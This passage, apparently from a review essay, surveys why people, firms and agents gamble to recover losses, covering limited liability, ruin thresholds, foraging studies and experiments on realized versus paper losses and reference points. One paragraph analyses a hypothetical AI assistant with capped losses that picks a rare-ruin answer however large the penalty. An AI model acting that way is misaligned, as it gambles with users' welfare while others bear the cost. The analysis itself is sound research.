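Jensen and Meckling (1976) compared an owner like this to someone who plays poker with borrowed money and can lose very little of his own. They treated shares in an indebted company as a call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date. When the debt falls due, the shareholders can buy the company back from its lenders by repaying them, or they can walk away. They receive the value of the assets minus the debt, or nothing if the debt is larger.

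This makes uncertainty valuable to them. If the assets are certain to be worth exactly as much as the debt, the shares are worthless. If the assets are equally likely to be worth $20 million more or $20 million less than the debt, the shares are worth $10 million on average.

Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, give an example in which an owner invests 80, using 10 of her own and 70 from lenders. A safe project returns 80, and a risky one returns 60 or 100 with equal probability. If she owes the lenders 70, the safe project leaves her with 10 and the risky one with an average of 15. She would even prefer a risky project that returned 50 or 94, which on average would leave her with 12 but lose 8 of the original 80.

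If lenders foresee this, they charge her for it. In the example, bankruptcy also costs 10, so they demand 90 instead of 70, and her average payoff falls to 5. She would be better off if she could commit to the safe project, but she can't. Insured depositors have little reason to charge a bank for this risk, which is one reason economists worry more about banks.

The option also leads the owner to prefer a different bet than the prospect-theory agent does. When that agent was $100 down and could choose among fair bets to win $50, $100 or $200, it preferred the $100 bet. Suppose an owner's company is $100 short of what it owes and she has the same choice. The first two bets are worth nothing to her, because even a win leaves no money after the debt. She takes the $200 bet, which has a one-in-three chance of leaving her with $100.

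### A coin toss with capped losses

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that maximise their total expected reward but must stop when their budget reaches zero. In one example, the agent chooses each round between a sure reward of 1 and a coin toss that wins or loses 10. The toss is worth zero on average, so an agent that bore all its losses would never choose it.

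But the agent cannot lose more than its budget, b. If b is below 10 and there is one round left, the toss is worth half of 10 minus half of b. It therefore beats the sure reward when:

5 − b/2 > 1, or b < 8

An agent with a budget of 2 values the toss at 4, four times the sure reward. Its history doesn't affect its choice, so an agent that started with 2 chooses the same as one that started with 100 and lost 98.

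With more rounds to play, an agent that goes bankrupt also loses its future rewards. If it has a budget of 1 and three rounds left, it still does slightly better by starting with the toss, which leaves it with 6.875 on average, compared with 6.5 if it doesn't. With ten rounds left, it can reach 11 by taking the sure reward every time, while starting with the toss gives it only 10 on average. So an agent with limited liability may act carefully for most of its life and start taking reckless gambles near the end.

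Companies that need to keep borrowing have a similar reason to be cautious. In a two-period version of their example, Berg and Heider give the owner 30 of her own money and 70 of debt. If she takes the safe project first, she keeps her 30 and can borrow cheaply again. If she takes the risky one and it fails, lenders will expect her to gamble and charge her more, which reduces her average payoff to 27.5. This may help explain why the evidence on debt and risk is mixed. Of the studies Berg and Heider surveyed, about a third found that companies with more debt took more risk, a third found the opposite, and a third found that companies with medium debt took the least risk.

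Harsher penalties do not deter an agent whose losses are capped. Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant that tries to maximise a user's satisfaction and stops when the user's accumulated satisfaction reaches zero. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. On average, the moderate answer adds 7 points and the detailed answer adds 4.5. But if the user has 10 points left and this is the last exchange, the assistant can lose at most 10 with either answer. The moderate answer then adds 8 points on average and the detailed answer adds 9, so the assistant gives the detailed answer. Its average would still be 9 if the penalty were a million points instead of 100.

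The detailed answer is a rare-ruin bet. Prospect theory differs here too, because its weights usually make an agent wary of such bets. The designer could instead reward a safer action more generously. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that this can always work if the safer action and the dangerous one have no outcomes in common. If they share some outcomes, a bonus for those outcomes also makes the dangerous action more attractive.

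A more direct remedy is to make the agent bear the losses. The Mercatus Center's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* considers making bank shareholders cover losses that now fall on deposit-guarantee agencies. The remedy is based on the assumption that banks gamble because others bear the losses, but Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) found in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* that distressed banks generally reduced their risks.

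### Gambling near certain ruin

Even an agent that bears all of its losses may gamble if it is heading for ruin anyway. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) models an agent whose resources go up or down at each step. If they reach zero, the agent suffers a catastrophe from which it can't recover. The agent is risk neutral, but it discounts the future, so a reward or penalty counts for slightly less if it comes a step later.

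In one of Chen's examples, conditions are declining. A safe action reduces the agent's resources by 16 units. A gamble has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 18. The catastrophe carries a penalty of 100,000, and each step of delay reduces the weight of later outcomes by 5%.

The agent compares the two actions using the Bellman equation, which adds the immediate reward of an action to the discounted value of the position it leads to. If V(S) is the value of having S units, the comparison is:

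Safe: −16 + 0.95 × V(S − 16)

Gamble: 0.4 × [30 + 0.95 × V(S + 30)] + 0.6 × [−50 + 0.95 × V(S − 50)]

V(S) is the larger of the two, or −100,000 if S is zero or less.

Suppose the agent has 10 units left. The safe action would ruin it at the next step and has a value of −95,016. The gamble would probably ruin it too, but a win would take it to 40 units, enough for two safe steps, to 24 and then 8, before it had to gamble again. The gamble therefore has a higher value, about −86,800, so the agent takes it. The agent gambles whenever it has 16 units or fewer, because the safe action would then ruin it immediately, and plays safe when it has more.

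Both actions lose resources on average, so the agent eventually reaches zero whatever it does. Gambling delays this, which helps the agent only because a later catastrophe counts for less. Without discounting, the penalty would be 100,000 whichever action the agent chose, so it would have no reason to gamble.

The penalty for ruin also has to be large, above roughly 360 with these numbers, for the agent to gamble at 10 units. If ruin carried no penalty beyond the lost resources, the agent would take the safe action and lose 16, because the gamble loses at least 18 on average. A harsher penalty can therefore lead this agent to gamble, whereas it makes no difference under limited liability.

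When conditions are improving, the same kind of agent becomes cautious near ruin. In another of Chen's examples, the safe action gains 1 unit, while the gamble has a 65% chance of gaining 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, but the agent refuses it until it has 30 units, because staying alive lets it collect larger gains later. Chen solved 495 versions of the problem, and in all 69 with declining conditions, the agent gambled when it was closest to ruin.

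This only partly resembles prospect theory's pattern of caution over gains and risk-seeking over losses, although Chen presents it as similar. When conditions are improving, the agent's value curve is convex near ruin and concave further away, much like prospect theory's curve around its reference point. But the agent plays safe on the convex part, where a prospect-theory agent would gamble. Its behavior depends on where ruin lies and whether its resources are growing, and it has no reference point separating gains from losses.

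### Hungry birds and people short of money

Biologists call a version of this idea the energy-budget rule. A small bird in winter must build up enough energy by dusk to survive the night. Suppose it needs 50 units, has 10, and can choose between two feeders that each provide 30 on average by dusk. The steady feeder always provides 30, so the bird will die if it feeds there. If the amount from the variable feeder follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the bird has a 16% chance of surviving. A bird that starts with 30 units should choose the steady feeder because it guarantees survival, while the variable one carries a 16% risk of death.

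The rule developed from an experiment by Caraco and colleagues on small birds called yellow-eyed juncos. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, the juncos preferred a steady supply of seeds when they had plenty of energy and a variable one when they were short of it.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find this switch. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) reports that only 10 of 35 studies found it when experimenters changed the animals' energy budgets. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice that had enough food and water were indifferent between a safe and a risky option, but hungry or thirsty mice preferred the safe one. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* gives the rule weak support. Rats spent less time at risky food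 patches when travel between patches was quick, but this aversion disappeared when travel was slow, which made food harder to get.

Some of these experiments may not have created the conditions the rule requires, because a hungry laboratory animal isn't necessarily at risk of dying by nightfall. Houston and Rosenström also point out that the rule never predicts that an animal near the survival threshold will abandon the variable option after a bad result, yet monkeys and people often do.

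They also reject the claim that the energy-budget rule gives prospect theory an evolutionary justification. The rule describes a rational response to a survival threshold, and low reserves alone don't make gambling worthwhile. A bird that will still reach dusk with energy to spare should avoid risk, even if its reserves are well below what it expected. A prospect-theory agent in the same position would be inclined to gamble if it took its expectation as its reference point.

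De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, applied the threshold idea to people. They reasoned that someone who can only just meet her basic needs should avoid risk, while someone who can't meet them has little more to lose by gambling. They asked 472 adults in Britain and France to choose between a 50% chance of €800 and various sure amounts. As people's sense of financial security fell, they first took fewer risks and then more, as predicted.

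The pattern did not appear when de Courson and colleagues used income relative to unavoidable costs instead. That may be because income failed to cover those costs in only 1.6% of cases. The gambles were also hypothetical, and the measure of security was based on people's fears of destitution and of losing their home or job. People who take more risks in general may have more reason for such fears, so the survey can't establish that desperation caused the risk-taking.

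Experimenters can avoid that problem by setting the threshold themselves. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* describes experiments by Mishra and Lalumière in which people had to earn a minimum amount or fail the task. Participants chose riskier options as the safe one became less likely to earn them enough.

### Punishment, overconfidence, sunk costs and selection

A trader or political leader may gamble because she expects a punishment that will not get much worse if her losses grow. If a bank will fire a trader for losing $1 million, and would do no more if she lost $50 million, she has little reason to stop at $1 million. Downs and Rocke's leader who fears removal is in the same position. Unlike the insolvent owner, such a person may be content to break even, because that would save her job.

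Overconfidence can lead an agent to gamble even if she has no particular fear of loss. A gambler who thinks she has a 60% chance of winning a bet, when her real chance is 45%, will take it whether she is ahead or behind. Overconfidence explains why she gambles more when she is behind only if her confidence rises after losses, perhaps because she thinks she is due for a win.

In sunk-cost reasoning, people continue with a project because they have already spent money on it. This gives them a reason to put more money into the same project, but not into an unrelated bet with the same chance of recovering the loss. A prospect-theory agent would be equally happy with either.

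Selection can produce a group of gamblers even if no one becomes more willing to take risks after a loss. For example, a bank might have 1,000 traders who are all behind, half of whom always take large risks and half of whom never do. If 40% of the risk-takers recover, none of the others do, and the bank fires everyone still behind at the end of the year, the 200 who remain are all risk-takers. New recruits who copy them will learn to gamble too.

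Selection also affects who falls behind, because people who take larger risks are more likely to lose a lot. Suppose 900 traders stake $1,000 on each of four fair coin tosses, and another 100 stake $10,000 on each toss. About 31 traders will end up at least $20,000 down, all of them from the group with the larger stakes. Someone who compared them with the other traders might conclude that large losses had made them reckless, although none of them had changed their stakes. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to follow the same people before and after their losses.

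### Predictions that separate the explanations

The table below compares what each explanation predicts. "Accepting the loss" means the agent comes to count its present position as zero, while its wealth, prospects and available bets stay the same. "Full liability" means the agent must pay all further losses itself. Full liability is hard to impose on someone who has little left, because no one can collect $1 million from a person who has $1,000.

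| Explanation | Who bears the further loss? | Is exact break-even especially attractive? | Does full liability stop the gambling? | Does accepting the loss stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Can be the agent alone | Yes | No | Usually, if the bet is fair or worse |
| Limited liability | Mostly lenders, insurers or an employer | No, the owner profits only beyond it | Yes, if the bet is worse than stopping on average | No |
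| Ruin boundary | Can be the agent alone | Only if it is also the survival threshold | No, and a harsher penalty can encourage it | No |
| Private punishment | Mostly the employer or the country | Yes, if it is enough to avoid punishment | Only if the agent's own cost then rises with the loss | No |
| Overconfidence | Anyone | No | Not if the agent still expects to win | No |
| Sunk-cost reasoning | Anyone | Not necessarily, the agent favors the same project | No | Probably, if it also writes off the project |
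| Selection | Anyone | Only if survival depends on reaching it | Not directly, since no one has to respond to incentives | No |

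## Laboratory experiments on people who have just lost

In a laboratory, who loses depends on a die roll or coin toss, so the losers were not more reckless to begin with. They have no lenders to absorb their losses and no job that depends on recovering them. If they still take more risks after losing, the more likely cause is how they feel about the loss.

People reliably take more risks when an experimenter describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. DeKay repeated such a test in 2026 with 1,697 people and found the same effects that DeKay and Dou (2024) reported in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. Experiments on people who have already lost something give much less consistent results.

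### A chance to win it all back

Thaler and Johnson published the best-known early experiments in 1990. In one question, a person who had just lost $30 chose between doing nothing and gambling again (Reading the Markets, *Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots*, 2009). According to Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri (*The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, 2016), participants were mostly less willing to gamble after a loss, but they were more willing when a bet could win back everything they had lost. Thaler and Johnson called this the break-even effect.

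Thaler and Johnson's participants tended to refuse bets that could recover only part of an earlier loss and accept bets that could recover all of it. Prospect theory has trouble explaining this combination. If someone who is $30 down keeps her original reference point, the 1992 formula predicts that she will accept a fair coin toss for $10 as well as one for $30. If she has reset it to her current wealth, the formula predicts that she will refuse both. Thaler and Johnson proposed that people who have lost try to avoid losing more, unless a win would cancel the earlier loss completely.

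Schneider and colleagues got a different result in their own experiments with hypothetical choices between pairs of 50/50 gambles. Some students also faced a run of gambles in which every outcome was a loss. These students took more risks on the ordinary gambles, and continued to do so after the all-loss gambles ended. In the first experiment, the all-loss gambles left them about $2,500 down on average, and no ordinary gamble could win them more than $150, so the chance to break even on the next bet can't explain their behavior. Feeling unlucky probably doesn't explain it either, since everyone got the better outcome of a gamble about half the time.

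### Paying up before the last bet

Imas (2016) argued in *The Realization Effect* that studies of this question disagree because some make people settle their losses and others don't. A loss is realized when the person hands over the money; until then it is a paper loss, still open in an account. Imas proposed that people still measure a paper loss from their original reference point, but that paying it moves the reference point to their present position.

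He tested this with a die. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated the experiment with 203 people in Mannheim. Each participant received an envelope with €8 in cash. In each of four rounds, she could bet up to €2 on a number the computer gave her. If the die landed on it, she received seven times her stake; otherwise she lost it. After the third round, half of the participants settled up, and those who were behind handed the experimenter their losses from the envelope. The other half saw their totals on a screen, but no money changed hands. Everyone could then bet in the fourth round.

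The table shows how much people who had lost all three rounds changed their stakes for the last one.

| | Imas | Merkle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss still on paper | +23 cents | +4 cents |
| Loss paid | −15 cents | −12 cents |
| Gap | 38 cents | 16 cents |

Imas's figures come from just over 50 people, and those of Merkle and colleagues from 115. The replication had at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but its gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 34 cents, which excludes Imas's gap of 38 cents.

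In the replication, people with paper losses hardly raised their stakes, so the part of the original result that matters most here did not replicate. People who had paid their losses cut their stakes by about as much as in the original. When Merkle and colleagues pooled the two data sets, the gap between the two groups was 24 cents and clearly significant. This probably overstates the effect, because the pool includes the small study that first reported it.

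Settling up also made people more cautious when they were ahead. Among the 71 participants with a gain after three rounds, those who had collected their winnings cut their stakes by 9 cents, while those who had not collected raised theirs by 13 cents. Settling up therefore seems to reduce betting in general, not only by stopping people from chasing losses. Losers who had paid even staked 22 cents less than they had in the first round, before they had any losses.

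The 1992 formula predicts a much larger effect than either experiment found. The average loser in the Mannheim group that didn't pay was €2.67 down and needed to stake 45 cents to win it back. The formula predicts that she would stake about 70 cents if she still counted from her original €8, and nothing if she counted from her present position. In the last round, people with paper losses staked an average of 82 cents, and people who had paid staked 68 cents. The formula also predicts that people would stake nothing in the first round, when they staked over 90 cents.

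Betting on the die was also profitable on average. It returned €1.17 for every euro staked, so a risk-neutral person would have bet the full €2 every time. People who bet more after losing took more risk but also raised their expected winnings, so the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted a bet that loses money on average to recover their losses.

### When the bet usually wins

A bet on one number of a die is fairly unlikely to win. Merkle and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 304 people in total, in which they raised the chance of winning and lowered the payout to keep the average return about the same. The table shows how people who were behind after three rounds changed their stakes.

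| Chance of winning | Payout per €1 staked | People behind | Loss on paper | Loss paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | €7.00 | 115 | +4 cents | −12 cents |
| 1 in 2 | €2.33 | 37 | 0 cents | −8 cents |
| 5 in 6 | €1.40 | 70 | −4 cents | −9 cents |

The gap between people with paper losses and people with paid losses was 8 cents with the even-chance bet and 5 cents with the bet that usually wins. Neither gap was close to significant, and people with paper losses did not raise their stakes in either experiment.

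One possible reason is that these bets offered less chance of recovery. Nobody could win more than €2.66 in the last round of the even-chance experiment. People with paper losses small enough to recover raised their stakes by an average of 11 cents, while those too far behind cut theirs by 38 cents. This fits Thaler and Johnson's break-even effect, but the comparison included only 22 people and the difference was not significant.

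The bet that usually wins is a weaker test than it looks, because people with paper losses were already staking an average of €1.67 out of a possible €2 and had little room to increase their stakes. The bet also resembles a rare-ruin bet only in its odds. Merkle and colleagues could not pair the high chance of winning with a sevenfold loss, because the laboratory's rules did not allow participants to lose more than they had received.

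Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, let people choose the shape of their gambles, and they tended to choose negatively skewed ones, which usually win a little and occasionally lose a lot. They took less risk after a loss and more after a gain, and it made little difference whether the outcome was realized or only on paper. Her results are also hard to reconcile with prospect theory's weighting function, since people who overweight rare large losses should dislike such gambles.

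### Cashing out on a gambling website

If paying a loss stops people chasing it, gambling companies could reduce harm by making customers withdraw their money between sessions. *A Clean Slate* (Zhang, Imas and Clark, 2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 689 people who had gambled in the past year. Each started with an imaginary $10 and made nine bets. Each bet had a one-in-three chance of returning 2.5 times the stake, so it lost about 17 cents per dollar on average. After six bets, when everyone in the sample was behind, half withdrew their remaining money from one simulated website and deposited it on another. The others saw their balance and carried on.

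Among the 227 people without gambling problems, those who cashed out cut their next bet, while those who only saw their balance raised it. The difference was about 7 percentage points of their remaining money. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of cashing out among the 239 people at risk of gambling problems or the 223 who already had them. The differences between the three groups were not significant either, so the researchers could not conclude that cashing out works less well for people with gambling problems.

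On average, the two higher-risk groups cut their bets after losses even without cashing out, so there was no overall increase for cashing out to prevent. Problem gamblers still staked more throughout.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt the reference-point explanation. About 64% of the people who cashed out remembered correctly how much they had left after the sixth bet, compared with 38% of the others. If remembering the balance means accepting the loss, people who remembered it correctly should have chased less, but their chasing didn't differ significantly from that of people who remembered it wrongly.

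How an experimenter arranges the payment also seems to matter. Merkle and colleagues tried an online version in which participants typed "closed" to transfer their money. They found the realization effect when they copied Imas's online experiment exactly, but the effect was fragile when they made modest changes to the design. Stivers, Tsang and colleagues used lottery tickets in *Behavior When the Chips Are Down* (2020). According to Zhang and colleagues, the participants in that study chased losses whether or not they had realized them.

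### Plans to stop, and what people did

Experiments with a few rounds show how people react to a loss but not whether they had planned to react that way. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2025), Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues compared people's plans with their behavior, using brokerage records and experiments with 2,621 participants. Their results, which they also reported in a 2023 working paper, closely match Barberis's casino model, in which a gambler plans to quit if he is losing but then keeps gambling.

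In the main experiment, participants could bet 50 cents on a fair coin toss up to 26 times. They received $13, enough to cover losing every toss, and could stop whenever they liked. Another group was offered the same bets but first had to set the gain and the loss at which they would stop. These limits were binding, so people had a reason to choose them carefully.

Of those who chose to play under binding limits, 84% set a loss limit smaller than their gain limit. On average, they would stop once they had won $7.99 or lost $4.20. By contrast, people without limits were more than 20 percentage points more likely to continue after the first toss if they had lost than if they had won.

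That gap shows that people did not follow the kind of plan most of the other group had made. It does not measure how much losing increased anyone's appetite for risk, because it partly reflects winners leaving early.

Quitting early when behind produces many small losses and a few large gains (positive skew), while continuing when behind and quitting when ahead produces many small gains and a few large losses (negative skew). Heimer and colleagues simulated the binding plans and found a skew of about +0.25, with 49% of players ending behind. In the group without limits, only 36% ended behind and the skew was negative, though only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The difference between the two distributions was clearer (p = 0.018).

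People were also more likely to play if they could set binding limits. About 95% of them did, 13 percentage points more than in the group without such limits. At least some people therefore seem to know they will have trouble stopping. But they overestimate how well limits they can ignore will restrain them. In another experiment, with 149 participants, people were about as willing to play when their limits were not binding, but 81% of those who reached a limit kept playing.

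The pattern reversed when Heimer and colleagues changed the question. They asked 160 people, after their first toss, to state the most they would be willing to win and lose in total. The options were the same as before, but people now chose to stop sooner after losses than after gains, much as the planners had. This is hard to explain if losing simply makes people want risk. People who keep gambling after a loss may be reacting to the next toss without thinking about where a series of tosses could lead.

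### Traders who moved their limits

The brokerage records cover 187,521 traders from more than 150 countries between 2013 and 2015. The traders mostly bet on exchange rates, usually with borrowed money. The median position had leverage of 100 to 1, so a 1% move in the wrong direction would wipe out the trader's stake. The brokerage required traders to set a gain limit and a loss limit when they opened a position, but traders could change either limit later or close the position themselves.

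The traders' plans were less cautious than those in the laboratory. About 46% of traders most often set the loss limit closer to the opening price than the gain limit, while 32% most often did the reverse. Of individual positions, 39% had the loss limit closer and 34% had the gain limit closer.

When a position lost money, traders most often moved the loss limit further away. When it gained, they most often closed it before it reached the gain limit. In simulations based on past prices, their original limits produced returns with a skew of +0.3, but their actual returns had a skew of −3.29. Fewer than 40% of positions closed at a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

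Moving a loss limit is close to a rare-ruin bet. The price will often recover, and the trader avoids a loss she would otherwise have taken. If it keeps falling, she loses far more than she planned to risk. She might refuse such a bet if someone offered it all at once, but she can take it in small steps, like the agent that refused six doublings as a single gamble but accepted them one at a time.

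Overconfidence could produce the same behavior. Heimer and colleagues did not know what the traders believed about future prices, so they could not rule it out in the brokerage data. In *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) found that people who sell more often for a gain become overconfident in their investing ability, apparently because they judge themselves by their realized gains and losses. In their experiments, this led people to take more risk. A trader who closes her winning positions and leaves her losing ones open may therefore think she is doing well while her paper losses grow. The coin-toss experiments avoid this problem because participants knew the odds and could not think they were skilled at tossing coins.

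### Small stakes and the experimenter's money

Participants in the Mannheim experiments could not leave with less money than they had when they arrived. Someone who handed back €2.67 was returning part of a gift she had just received, which may feel different from losing her savings. Heimer and colleagues checked how much this mattered by offering a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, without first giving people money to invest. Only 24% accepted a single coin toss, a much lower share than in the main experiment. But the differences between the groups stayed about the same size, so the gift seems to affect how much people gamble more than how they respond to losing.

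Few of the bets were expected to lose money. The Mannheim lotteries made money on average, and Heimer and colleagues' coin was fair. Zhang and colleagues offered a losing bet, but the money was imaginary and participants received the same fee whatever happened. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much real money people would give up, on average, for a chance to recover.

Laboratory experiments also can't show what people do when a further loss would ruin them, or when only a win can save them from ruin. University ethics boards would not allow an experiment with very large losses, as Mujcic and Powdthavee (2025) point out in *How do humans respond to large realized losses?* They instead studied a setting outside the laboratory in which most people lost more than £90,000.

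## Which reference point people use, and how fast it moves after a loss

Imas considered two reference points, the original stake and the present position, but a loser might use others.

Suppose an agent started with $100, now has $60, and can bet $40 on a fair coin toss. It will end with $60 if it declines, and with $100 or $20 if it bets. The table uses the 1992 value function and weights each outcome by its actual probability.

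| Reference point | Value of keeping $60 | Value of tossing | Choice | Lowest chance of winning it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | −57.8 | −53.2 | Toss | 45.7% |
| $60 | 0 | −16.1 | Keep | 69.2% |
| $20 | 25.7 | 23.6 | Keep | 54.3% |
| $140 | −106.4 | −104.9 | Toss, narrowly | 48.4% |

The money and the coin are the same in every row. Like the gambler who was $100 down, the agent tosses if it still counts from where it started and refuses if it has written off the loss. If it counts from $20, every outcome is a gain or zero, where the curve is concave and the agent avoids risk. If it counts from $140, it will still be $40 short after a win, so the toss appeals to it only slightly.

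### Where the reference point might come from

The reference point is $100 if people use their starting position and $60 if they use the status quo. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1991 that people usually measure gains and losses from their current position, but that aspirations, expectations, norms and comparisons with others can also influence the reference point.

A goal could set the reference point at $140. The online text *Reference dependence* repeats an example from Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) about two women who each stop, exhausted, after 35 sit-ups. Sally's goal was 31 and Trish's was 39, so Sally is pleased and Trish is disappointed. Company profit targets may work similarly.

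If an agent compares itself with a rival, its reference point could be almost anywhere. It is behind and gambles if the rival has $140, but it is ahead and keeps its money if the rival has $20. Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, in *Reference Point Formation*, compared three possible reference points: a status quo payoff, the average amount that participants' peers expected to earn, and the amount the experimenter said he expected participants to earn. The status quo was the most common, followed by the experimenter's figure and then peers' expectations. But an average across strangers is a poor substitute for a rival's earnings, and a trader may care much more about the person at the next desk.

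People might also measure gains and losses from the most they can be sure of getting. Refusing the toss guarantees $60, while tossing guarantees only $20, so the reference point is $60. Under this rule, the reference point is the agent's present position whenever the agent can keep what it has by stopping and might end up worse off by betting. Such an agent would never be in the loss domain when deciding whether to chase a loss.

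### Expectations

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that people measure gains and losses against what they recently expected. They define the reference point as the outcomes a person thought possible, and the probabilities she gave them, between first focusing on the decision and shortly before the outcome. For example, if she learns that she will not receive $100 she has long expected, she believes the news at once but still counts the missing $100 as a loss five minutes later.

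In this theory, surprise losses and expected losses lead to opposite choices. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin consider someone who faces a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If she expected to pay nothing, the premium is a sure loss, and she prefers to go uninsured. If she expected to pay the $55, the premium is neither a gain nor a loss. Going uninsured then gives her an even chance of ending up $55 better off or $45 worse off than she expected. Losses count about twice as much as gains, so she buys the insurance.

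A gambler who has had time to expect her loss should therefore stop chasing it, unless she also expected to keep gambling. In that case her reference point is the gamble itself. She compares each possible result with each result she expected, and averages the comparisons.

For the agent with $60, this changes the answer. If it expected to keep the $60, keeping it has a value of zero and tossing has a value of −16.1, so it keeps the money. If it expected to toss, the $60 feels partly like a loss of $40, compared with the $100 it might have had, and partly like a gain of $40, compared with the $20. Keeping the money is then worth −16.1 and tossing is worth −14.8, so it tosses. (Kőszegi and Rabin also count the money itself, but that makes no difference here because the toss is fair.)

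The agent would therefore carry out whichever of the two plans it formed. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people pick the best of the plans they would carry out, which here is to stop, but a gambler who arrives expecting to play all night has picked the plan to keep playing.

Experiments on expectations have given mixed results. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Falk and colleagues varied how much people could expect to earn from a task. People with higher expectations worked longer and earned more, as the theory predicts. In *Expectations as Endowments*, Marzilli Ericson and Fuster (2011) also found support for the theory in experiments where people exchanged and valued goods. Camerer and colleagues repeated that study in 2016 and did not find a significant effect in the same direction.

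*Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* tested whether expectations could explain why people value something more once they own it. In two experiments with mugs and pens, the groups differed only in how likely people were to end up with each item. Expectations alone did not reproduce any of the endowment effect.

One possible explanation for these failures is that people have to absorb a probability before it becomes their reference point. *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* describes four experiments that repeated earlier unsuccessful designs but also gave people visual or physical impressions of the probabilities. The results supported the theory better in the experiments on ownership, but not in those on effort. If this explanation is right, a trader who knows she will probably lose, but has not yet absorbed it, may still judge her results against the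 profit she had hoped for.

Sprenger and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes*, offer a different explanation. The theory predicts that changing people's expectations will have opposite effects on those who weigh losses more heavily and those who weigh gains more heavily, so an average over both groups can hide both effects. Sprenger and colleagues found the predicted differences in an experiment and again in an exact replication. These results support the theory, but they also mean that a researcher has to know how each person weighs gains and losses before she can say what the theory predicts.

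### Working backwards from choices

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, tried to infer people's reference points from their choices. They asked 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova to each make 70 choices between pairs of options, most of them gambles. Each person had a one-in-three chance of playing out one choice for real, and those who did won more than half an average week's wages. Baillon and colleagues estimated each person's value curve, loss aversion, probability weights and rule for setting a reference point.

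Which outcomes count as losses depends on the rule for choosing a reference point. Suppose one option pays 100 or nothing with equal probability, and the other has a 25% chance of paying 75 and otherwise pays 25. Someone who uses the status quo sees no losses in either option. Someone who uses 25, the most she can guarantee herself, sees getting nothing as a loss. A bolder person might use 75, the smaller of the two top prizes, and see 25 as a loss too.

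In a study by Baillon and colleagues, about 30% of participants used the status quo as their reference point, and another 30% used the amount they could be sure of getting. About 20% used the gamble itself, in line with Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, and 10% used the smaller of the two options' top prizes. The share using the gamble itself fell to 10% when Baillon and colleagues left probability weighting out of the expectation-based rules, as Kőszegi and Rabin do.

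When the researchers held back one question at a time, the fitted rules predicted about 70% of the answers. That is probably close to the best any theory could do, since people who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

These results seem to suggest that most people would refuse the $40 toss, because the two most common rules both give a reference point of $60. But nobody in the experiment had lost anything before choosing, so each person's starting position was also her current position. The experiment can't show which of the two a "status quo" person would use after a loss. Baillon and colleagues also did not test reference points based on goals or earlier choices.

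### A sure option that feels bad

Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, suggest that people choosing between a sure option and a gamble use the sure option as their reference point, but do not always feel neutral about it. In one study, 1,200 people considered a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning or losing a sum between $5 and $500. They said whether they would take the bet, then rated how they would feel about taking it, refusing it, winning and losing. The bet was accepted by 20% of those who expected to feel good about refusing it, compared with 64% of those who expected to feel bad about refusing it.

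Of those who felt good about refusing, 91% expected a loss to change their feelings more than an equal win would. Almost everyone who felt bad about refusing expected the win to change their feelings more.

On this view, someone who has fallen from $100 to $60 might take $60 as her reference point and still toss the coin, because she hates having $60 and cares more about a win than about a further loss. Under prospect theory, she would make the same choice because her reference point is still $100.

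Mellers and Yin report that their theory accounted for 85% of people's choices between a safe and a risky job and 83% of choices about a disease outbreak, compared with 74% and 73% for prospect theory. The comparison rather favors their theory, because it used each person's own ratings of the options, while prospect theory had to make the same prediction for everyone who saw the same question. People also gave their ratings after choosing, so someone who had just turned down a bet may have said she felt good about refusing it in order to be consistent.

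### How far it moves

Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, asked 138 finance students to imagine buying a share for $30 and being delighted a month later to find it at $36. The students then named the price that would make them just as happy this month. A student whose reference point was still $30 should say $36, and one whose reference point had risen to $36 should say $42. The average answer was $40.24, so the reference point had moved up by $4.24, or 71% of the gain.

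Another 141 students imagined that the share had fallen to $24, and named the price it would next have to fall to for them to feel just as sad again. Their average answer was $21.49, which implies that the reference point had moved down by only $2.51, or 42% of the loss. The reference point moved further after both gains and losses when students imagined selling the share and buying it back, as it should if settling a loss resets the reference point.

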